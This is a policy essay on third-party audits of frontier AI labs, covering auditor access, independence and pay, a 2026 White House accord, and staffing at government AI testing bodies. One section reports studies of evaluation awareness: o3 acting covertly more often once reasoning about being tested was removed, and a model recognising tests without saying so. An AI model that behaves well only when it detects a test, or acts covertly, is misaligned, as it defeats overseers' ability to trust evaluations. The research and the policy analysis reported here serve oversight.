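For the third task, the researchers tested lie detection on four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the same scale, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with the layer nearest the output and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A probe with both that layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

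So an auditor checking for bias might reasonably give up white-box access in return for more queries, while one checking whether a lab has tampered with responses should not. But the numbers do not apply directly to audits of dangerous abilities, because the first two tasks used tiny models and none of the three involved hacking or biology. P is also only a lower bound, since a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. "Compute" here means the size of the probe, so the finding that it rarely matters does not show that a lab can safely restrict the computing power an auditor needs to run thousands of long tests.

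Auditors who look for deception have another reason to want white-box access. The earlier calculation about 300 clean tests assumed that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, published in May, Apollo Research (2026) argues that auditors can no longer assume this because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and change its behaviour. When Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found little deception, it warned that the model might have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

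In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo edited the chain of thought of the model o3. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the model acted covertly in 24.2% of cases, up from 13.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor with standard black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning partway through.

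Auditors who read a model's chain of thought can still miss that it has recognised a test, because it may not write that down. Anthropic examined the internals of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%.

Apollo Research asks for a minimum standard of access that includes the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning and models with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to "steer" a model by adjusting its activations so that it no longer treats the situation as a test. It further proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as a lab's own testers unless the lab can show that the evaluators do not need it. This last proposal may be the easiest for a lab to accept, because the lab would only have to extend tools it already uses. Apollo's business is evaluating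 models, so it would benefit from deeper access, but much of its evidence comes from the labs or from work it did with them.

Goyal and colleagues recount an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only the programming interface did not. But even with full access, the average score of their own lie detectors fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies the detectors had not been trained on. On one kind of lie, the detectors for two models did no better than chance. An auditor who looks inside a model and finds no sign of lying may have the wrong detector. Apollo's editing and steering experiments are less exposed to this problem because they show directly how behaviour changes, though steering might also fail to remove all of a model's suspicion.

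### Why labs worry about deeper access

Deeper access gives an auditor more to leak or steal. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and that white-box access might let them recover some of its weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack. Labs also need staff to supervise auditors, and the employees who know how to do this securely may be busy.

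Labs have some grounds for this concern. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its model LLaMA without adequately restricting what they could do with it, and the complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this as an example of accidental exposure. The study, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts, including people from AI labs, and three workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project.

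The study's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. The table below lists the "high" ratings for six kinds of access, with some of the protections the study recommends against those risks.

| What the auditor can do | Risks with a "high" rating | Ways to reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read outputs | Someone bypasses the safeguards | Limited testing periods, agreed procedures for reporting flaws |
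| Read the model's internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Secure enclaves, systems that block exports, logs of each session |
| Change the model's internals | Tampering, bypassed safeguards, weaponisation, access that outlasts the audit | Isolated copies for fine-tuning, vetting of auditors, automatic expiry |
| See training data | Someone reconstructs the lab's methods, accidental exposure | Need-to-know approval, separate compartments for data |
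| See internal test results | Accidental exposure | Secure document handling, security training |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Stolen login details, access that outlasts the audit | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions, automatic expiry |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real-world examples did not involve auditors. The matrix helps a lab decide how to protect itself, but it cannot show how often auditors leak secrets or whether a particular refusal of access is justified.

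Three points weaken the case for refusing deeper access outright. Even ordinary black-box access is rated high for one risk, so labs already accept some danger whenever they offer a model to the public. Reading a model's internals is much less risky than changing them, and a contract could allow auditors to do only the former. Most of the recommended protections, such as expiring login details, are standard in other industries.

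A lab can avoid another leak like LLaMA's by keeping the weights on its own servers while the auditor sends in tests and receives the results. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access. The lab can also bring the auditors to its offices. In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. By August 2026 METR's team was working in OpenAI's offices, though only for six days.

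Brundage and colleagues also suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers, where a few people examine a rival's confidential records but take no part in decisions that could exploit them. In an AI audit, a small group could examine the most sensitive material at the lab and report only its conclusions to the rest of the audit team. The other auditors would have to trust the group's judgement, and export rules might keep foreign auditors from joining it.

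Secure enclaves could reduce how much labs and auditors need to trust each other. An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. A lab could put its model's weights inside and an auditor could add private test questions, without either seeing what the other had put in. Because the questions would be hidden from the lab, it couldn't train its model to pass the test.

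OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had so far used only small systems that were not in commercial use. The trials suggest that the idea can work, but not yet that an auditor could run a long white-box evaluation of a leading model this way. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

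### Who controls the report

An enclave can keep a model's weights secret, but the lab may also want to keep the auditor's findings secret. Non-disclosure agreements cover those findings. The contract terms that Hurel and colleagues recommend include requirements that the auditor destroy data after an evaluation and tell the lab about dangerous abilities within a set number of hours.

There are good security reasons to require auditors to destroy transcripts and to report dangers only to the lab, but both terms can limit what the public learns. Without the transcripts, an auditor cannot easily defend a finding that the lab later disputes, and nobody else can re-examine the evidence. If the lab does nothing about a danger, the auditor cannot warn a government. A contract could avoid these problems by having a third party store the data and by naming officials whom the auditor may contact.

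Labs usually want to read a report before it comes out, and they may spot factual mistakes or details that would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues support giving companies a chance to correct errors as long as they cannot influence the conclusions. A right to approve the report is much stronger, because the lab can block a finding without showing that anything in it is wrong or dangerous. Reuters reported that Anthropic keeps this right over reports from evaluators it has not worked with before. A new evaluator might therefore soften its first report to earn more freedom with the second.

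Redactions do less damage if the auditor can say how much they matter. In its August report on the Hugging Face incident, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers could not see what was missing, but they knew the investigators did not think it changed the result. In its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, by contrast, METR warned that the company had removed most of the best evidence. If METR had not had the right to make these statements, the two reports would have looked equally complete.

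Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, thinks that publishing an auditor's verdict is not enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for auditors simply to "verify" that a lab is safe. Companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A verdict therefore depends heavily on the auditor's judgement, and other researchers need to see the evidence to decide whether they agree.

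Brundage and colleagues are more willing to rely on confidential audits, since investors already trust financial auditors who examine private records and publish only their conclusions. But financial auditors follow detailed standards that readers can look up. Until AI auditors have similar standards, Cotra's argument is stronger for questions such as whether a model would deceive its developers. It is weaker for simple factual questions, such as whether a lab ran the tests it promised, which an honest auditor with the right documents can answer clearly.

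Outsiders often cannot tell what kind of audit took place. Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, and many leave out details of the methods. They propose that auditors, like financial auditors, count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. An auditor can do so publicly only if its contract allows it to list what it asked for and did not receive.

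## How auditors are chosen and paid

An auditor with good access and the right to publish may still soften its report if the lab decides whether to rehire it. Auditor independence is the freedom to report bad findings without losing income, access or future work. Many AI auditors lack it because the lab selects them, negotiates their terms and can replace them. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the labs themselves or by outside assessors the labs picked. This is slightly exaggerated, since government testers in the United States and Britain also evaluate models.

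### What an honest report costs the auditor

Imagine an auditor whose contract with a lab is worth $1 million a year, about the least that Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit to cost. The other numbers here are invented. After a favourable report, the lab is 90% likely to renew the contract. After an unfavourable one, it is 40% likely to. The auditor can therefore expect:

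- 0.9 × $1 million = $900,000 after a favourable report
- 0.4 × $1 million = $400,000 after an unfavourable report

An auditor that gives an honest but unfavourable report loses an expected $500,000, because the report makes renewal of its contract less likely. For a contract worth V, the expected loss is V × (f − u), where f and u are the chances of renewal after a favourable and an unfavourable report.

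The auditor can avoid this loss without lying, by skipping a borderline test or accepting the lab's explanation for a failure. Its staff may sincerely think each choice is reasonable.

If an independent body draws next year's auditor at random from ten qualified firms, each firm has a 10% chance of getting the contract, whatever it wrote this year, so it can expect $100,000 either way. Because f and u are equal, a firm loses no expected income by reporting honestly. It expects less from this lab than before, but it has the same chance of being chosen to audit every other lab in the scheme.

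Random assignment works this well only if the lab has no other way to reward the auditor. If the lab also buys $400,000 of consulting from the firm, and a bad report makes the lab 50 percentage points less likely to keep buying it, an honest bad report again costs the firm an expected $200,000. Auditors who charge nothing can face the same pressure because they depend on labs for access. METR let labs withdraw silently from its pilot assessment partly because it needs good relationships with them. Taxpayers fund UK AISI, but Anthropic could still decline to submit a model to it.

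Letting labs choose their auditors can bias the results even when every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors, looking at the same borderline evidence, would object to 20%, 40% and 60% of releases. If every lab hires the most lenient one, the public will see objections to 20% of releases, compared with an average of 40% if auditors were assigned at random.

Random assignment gives an auditor no reason to work hard. If a thorough audit costs the firm $300,000 more than a superficial one and earns the same fee, the firm makes more money from the superficial one. Someone therefore has to check the auditors. If a checker repeats one audit in ten and always spots superficial work, the penalty must be more than $3 million to outweigh the $300,000 saved. Losing several years of future work might be a large enough penalty.

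### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of these ideas comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to the state regulator. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

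The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so plants could not bargain over it or withhold it.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
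- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their chimneys. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that let their clients pass.

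Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives changed their behaviour, and that the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the new system.

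The plants' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. This is a modest fall relative to how much readings vary between plants. Most of it came from the plants with the highest emissions, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The plants in the new system received the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. The arithmetic above suggests that the changes depend on each other. Repeat checks are a weak deterrent when a false report is worth half a million dollars to the auditor, but they would deter much more if the auditor gained nothing from it.

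### How far the result applies to AI

Gujarat's auditors measured physical quantities against a legal limit, so two competent teams testing the same chimney a few weeks apart should get similar results if the plant is running normally. A checker could also repeat some parts of an AI audit, such as measuring how often a fixed copy of a model completes a standard hacking task. But loss-of-control risk has no settled measure, so a checker who disagreed with the first auditor might be wrong.

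Paying auditors for accuracy is therefore the hardest part to copy. Without a true value to compare their findings against, a scheme would probably pay auditors for agreeing with the checker. An auditor who found a danger the checker had missed would then lose money for doing the better job, so auditors would have a reason to keep to conventional tests.

The small number of AI auditors also makes random assignment less useful. Auditors specialise, and a random draw could send a cyberattack expert to investigate deception. Drawing separately within each specialism might leave only one or two auditors to choose from. If a lab knows that one of three firms will audit it, it can try to stay on good terms with all three. Random assignment could also force a lab to admit a firm it did not trust with its secrets, so every auditor would need to meet security rules in advance.

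Yearly draws have another disadvantage, because a new auditor needs time to learn how a lab works. One solution is to draw an auditor for a single three-year term that the lab cannot shorten or renew. The auditor would have time to learn, and would still have no renewal to lose by writing a harsh report.

The plants in Gujarat could not opt out of audits, and they reported to a regulator that could punish them. That is probably why more accurate reports led to less pollution. An American lab can refuse an audit, and no federal agency has a general duty to act on bad findings. The EU is closer to Gujarat because the AI Office can order corrective measures. Where regulators lack that power, honest reports would still inform boards, customers and investors, but the fall in Gujarat's pollution is weak evidence that they would change how labs behave.

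Cutting the link between what auditors report and what they expect to earn is the simplest part of the experiment and the most likely to carry over to AI audits. It does not require agreement on how to measure danger.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord that includes outside audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Later reports name Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI.

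The companies made four commitments in the accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to adopt controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models (alignment means how well a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions), and to give the staff who oversee models enough authority to prevent the models from hacking. They also agreed to outside assessments and to have an independent board committee review internal progress reports.

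These commitments had no enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up their terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also argued that it is "very hard" for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Auditors do face this problem, but it is also a reason to set rules for their access and qualifications.

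The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
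| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it plans to build, and by when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The order of these deadlines favours the companies' managers. A company can hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards for the auditor to check, and before its board committee has met. At American public companies, by contrast, a committee of independent directors must appoint the financial auditor. The accord also has no deadline for the auditor to finish, as Stan points out, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and receive no findings for a year.

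Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, notes in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord has a more basic gap. It does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A company would keep its promise whether it hired the firm that helped design its controls to check only a few of them or let an experienced evaluator examine anything and publish the results. The gap is real, though Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

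It is unclear what counts as hiring an auditor under the accord. METR already works closely with several signatories but says it takes no money from leading labs. If only a paid auditor meets the commitment, the accord could steer labs towards the arrangement most likely to create a conflict of interest.

The December deadline may help by making auditors less dependent on any one client, because six large companies have to find auditors at about the same time. If the auditor in the earlier example has an 80% chance of replacing a lost contract with an equally valuable one, an unfavourable report costs it an expected $100,000 instead of $500,000. This assumes that other labs do not avoid auditors with a reputation for harshness. It also assumes that labs want well-qualified auditors, but the accord sets no minimum standard, so they can respond to a shortage by hiring worse ones.

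### Auditors' ties to labs and to effective altruism

Auditors can have conflicts of interest even if no lab pays them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading labs. Critics have also criticized evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and have worked on or funded AI safety research.

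The most specific complaint is about METR's investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Critics also cite an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR.

METR replies that it takes no funding from leading labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Labs and safety officials add that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people who have worked at the leading labs are well suited to evaluating those labs' models.

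Christiano was not on the board while the investigators were working, which answers part of the complaint but leaves open who should investigate OpenAI next time. American rules for financial audits would disqualify a member of the audit team whose spouse sat on the client's board during the audit. An AI auditor could apply the same rule by assigning other staff, though this would be harder for an organisation with only a few specialists than for a large accounting firm. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for staff who move between AI labs and auditors, in either direction. During that time, a former Anthropic employee could still help METR assess OpenAI or Google.

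Labs would usually prefer reassuring reports, but auditors with ties to effective altruism may have donors who worry about AI catastrophe and might prefer alarming ones. If such a donor were 90% likely to renew a $1 million grant after an alarming report and 70% likely after a reassuring one, a reassuring report would reduce the auditor's expected funding by $200,000. Even without money involved, worry about AI risk could bias an auditor, as could scepticism about it, but a rule excluding everyone with a view on the subject would exclude most of the experts.

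METR's published work shows no simple pattern of bias in either direction. Its November review of Anthropic's risk report, for instance, reached both a reassuring conclusion and an unwelcome one. One report cannot rule out bias, but critics can check whether the evidence supports each conclusion, as far as the lab's redactions allow, which is more useful than examining the reviewers' friendships.

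The proposed alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has a reason to please them. Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, but each lab would have to reveal secrets to competitors that benefit when it looks unsafe. Curi reports that some people consider such reviews unlikely because the competition is so fierce.

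There is no pool of qualified people without ties, so the practical course is to disclose the ties and limit their effect. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They would also standardise the terms of engagement, so that a lab could not shop around for an auditor willing to accept a narrower audit.

### A clearinghouse, accreditation and an overseer

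The memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes the biggest change in who chooses and pays auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh want a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. Labs that opted in would pay a fee to support the system. This would resemble the Gujarat arrangement if the clearinghouse paid auditors from a common fund and assigned them without regard to their past findings.

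Accreditation is a smaller step, and a private body could start it without new legislation. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialisms. An auditor might qualify to test cyber abilities, for example, but not to judge how a lab makes decisions. This would help a board identify competent firms. An auditor could still lose $500,000 by reporting honestly, because the lab could choose among accredited firms and drop the one that criticised it.

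The third proposal is an overseer that inspects the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues model this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, sets standards, inspects samples of their work and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, appoints its members and approves its rules. An AI version would likewise write standards for the government to approve, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

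| Proposal | Who would choose the auditor | Who would pay | Who would check the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Participating labs, through a fee | The clearinghouse |
| Accreditation alone | The lab | The lab | The accrediting body, mainly on qualifications |
| Overseer alone | The lab | The lab | The overseer, by inspecting audits |

Experience in accounting suggests that an overseer can find bad audits more easily than it can prevent them. The PCAOB estimated that in about 46% of the audits its staff reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Its inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But two decades of inspections have not eliminated bad audits, and companies still pay their own auditors.

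All three proposals would cost money. The leading labs can easily afford a $1 million audit, but smaller developers may not be able to. Desai warns that a process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market. A common fund could charge large labs more, though those labs might then expect more influence over how it worked. The clearinghouse proposal's fee is voluntary, so the labs with the most to hide could stay out. Their absence would be informative only if nearly every other lab had joined.

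Labs could also come to dominate the bodies meant to oversee them, a problem known as regulatory capture. Overseers need experts, and in a field this small most experts will have worked for labs or auditors, or hope to. Even the PCAOB has had trouble with staff moving to a firm it inspects. The accounting firm KPMG hired several former PCAOB staff, who obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG used the lists to improve its work on those audits, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the case. An AI overseer's test questions would be at least as valuable to a lab or an auditor as those lists were to KPMG.

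Governments can capture an overseer as well. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and they conclude that private auditors should do the testing under federal oversight. But their clearinghouse would also be federal, so a president who wanted to help or punish a lab might pressure the people who assign its auditor. Public rules and a random draw would make such pressure harder to hide.

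Audits can also make little difference. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system might protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found audit reports from only 18. The law gives employers considerable discretion over whether it covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it. An AI lab with similar discretion could commission a flattering audit of its safest product and leave its most capable internal model unexamined.

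Delay may be the most serious objection to the clearinghouse and the overseer. Congress created the PCAOB in July 2002, but regular inspections didn't begin until 2004, even though financial auditing already had detailed standards and thousands of trained auditors. AI auditing has neither, and Curi reports a general consensus that the federal government is unlikely to act soon.

Labs can make their auditors more independent without waiting for Congress. Each company that signed the accord could have its independent directors choose the auditor. It could also disclose the fee and any other business it does with the auditor, and offer a fixed term that managers cannot end early because of a bad report. It could include all of these terms in the contract it has promised to sign by 31 December.

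## Delay inside government

Government testers do not depend on fees from labs, but they can be too slow to use what a lab offers them. In April 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend American hospitals, banks and utilities against hackers. Weeks after the model's release, the agency still had no access to it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

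IFP does not say what delayed CISA, and several things could have. Before an agency can test a model, it needs money, skilled staff, an agreement with the lab, its lawyers' approval, secure computers and a manager with the authority to go ahead. If any one of these is missing, testing is delayed even when the rest are in place.

### CAISSI's budget and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts NIST's whole budget at $1.85 billion, so CAISI received about 0.5% of it. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised CAISI's annual budget to about $15 million.

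IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million for all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing power or contractors.

Both parties in Congress want to spend more on the centre. The president's budget request for 2027 included $27 million for it, and a bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. But Congress has to appropriate any money it authorises before the centre can spend it, and in November the Associated Press still gave the centre's budget as $10 million.

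The Commerce Department could act sooner. IFP says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of a $1.1 billion research account. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money, though NIST's other laboratories would lose that funding.

Even when an agency has the money to hire, filling a post takes months. Federal agencies took 101 days to fill a job in fiscal year 2024, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026). The office sets federal hiring policy and wants to cut this to 80 days. If an agency starts looking for a specialist on the day a lab offers it 30 days of access to a model, it will fill the post 71 days after the access ends at the 2024 speed, or 50 days after at the target speed. These figures cover federal jobs in general, and a post that needs a security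 clearance can take longer to fill.

The best candidates can also earn far more elsewhere. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. IFP notes that NIST can use special authorities to pay senior researchers above the usual limit, but a centre with $10 million can't do this often. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that he wants talented people to come to the centre for "tours of duty", under which they would accept lower pay for only a few years.

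Faster hiring would make little difference for now. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, describes six teams, including those for cyber, chemical and biological testing, all marked "not hiring at this time".

Buying equipment and expertise can also be slow. Agencies generally have to advertise large contracts and let companies compete for them. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to decide, and the agency usually has to pause the contract until then. IFP suggests other agencies could pay the centre to run evaluations for them, which would bring in money without a new appropriation, but it calls such measures piecemeal.

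The centre had completed at least 40 evaluations by May 2026, which is good evidence that a small team can test many models once it has agreements with the labs. The total is weaker evidence about delay, because NIST did not publish how long each evaluation took or how many results reached a lab in time to affect a release.

### Changes of leadership

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired that person within days, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

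Testers can work without a permanent director. NIST lists work on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, after Fall had left. It also lists guidance on handling AI incidents that the centre issued under its new name. A vacancy probably does more harm to decisions that only a senior person can make, such as whether to renegotiate an agreement with a lab, which model to test first when two arrive together, and how hard to press for a larger budget. An acting director who also runs the rest of NIST has less time for these decisions.

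Several other officials also have a say. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre in about April. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The same month, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

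The move could save time if the officials who test models can speak directly to those who decide what to do about them. It might also help the centre get more money. But it takes three experienced people out of a small organisation, and a lab may find it harder to tell whose approval counts. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Nobody has published figures on how long decisions took before or after the changes, so it is unknown how many days of delay the turnover caused.

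### Staffing in Britain and the EU

Britain and the EU compete for many of the same specialists.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year from Congress | About $80 million a year | €46.5 million ($55 million), as of autumn 2025 |
| Staff | Six small teams | About 250 in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical | More than 140 in June 2026, of whom over 40 worked on AI safety |
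| Pay | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary scale | Above normal civil service rates | $55,000–$120,000 in recent adverts, with little tax |
| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | Two directors in November 2026 | Head of AI safety appointed in December 2025, after 18 months without one |

UK AISI has grown fastest. It started in 2023 with £100 million, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The institute can pay more than other parts of the civil service. For many technical jobs it can also hire people of nearly any nationality, while the other two bodies require citizenship. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At its present rate of funding, CAISSI would need 16 years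 to receive that much. IFP calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does, CAISSI would get $850 million a year.

Britain has some of these problems too. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at UK AISI, told GovInsider (*Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*) that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff and that long security checks can keep experts out of classified discussions. UK AISI has also had an interim director, though by the end of November de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) had signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham* as directors.

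The EU AI Office has had a harder time hiring and keeping staff, despite its legal powers over labs. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that its hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office also felt political pressure to balance its staff among 27 nationalities. At least two of its employees left for UK AISI that year.

The EU AI Office's most senior technical posts stayed empty longest. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reports that nobody had led AI safety there since the office opened in June 2024. Applications closed in December 2024 for the post of lead scientific adviser, who guides the testing of advanced models. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced that an Oxford professor had the job as enforcement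 of the AI Act began, about 20 months after that deadline.

The two units that supervise advanced models and check compliance had 71 people when enforcement began in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts during 2027, for a total of about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the units need at least 200 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A panel of 60 independent experts will help in the meantime.

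Britain's advantage probably comes from several things, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributes. UK AISI's task is also easier in one respect, because it does research and testing but does not have to build legal cases against companies. A large staff does not guarantee access either, since labs can still refuse it.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, sets out the voluntary early-access scheme in four steps.

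The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". They had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, therefore advises on the process but does not lead it.

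A lab can ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold for designation. The director of the NSA decides after consulting at least three other officials. The government shares its assessments with labs "as appropriate", so a lab may learn that its model qualifies without learning why. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that this makes a designation hard to challenge.

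The government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it. The two sides must first agree on terms covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, how the government may use the model, and the risk that staff leak or steal it.

The lab and the government jointly choose the trusted partners, such as hospitals and banks, that will get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

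The agencies had a deadline for designing this process, but the order gives them none for answering a lab. WSGR Data Advisor warns that the lack of response deadlines makes it harder for labs to plan. The consequences could be worse for the government, because if the NSA takes three weeks to decide that a model is covered and the lab keeps its release date, a 30-day window shrinks to nine days.

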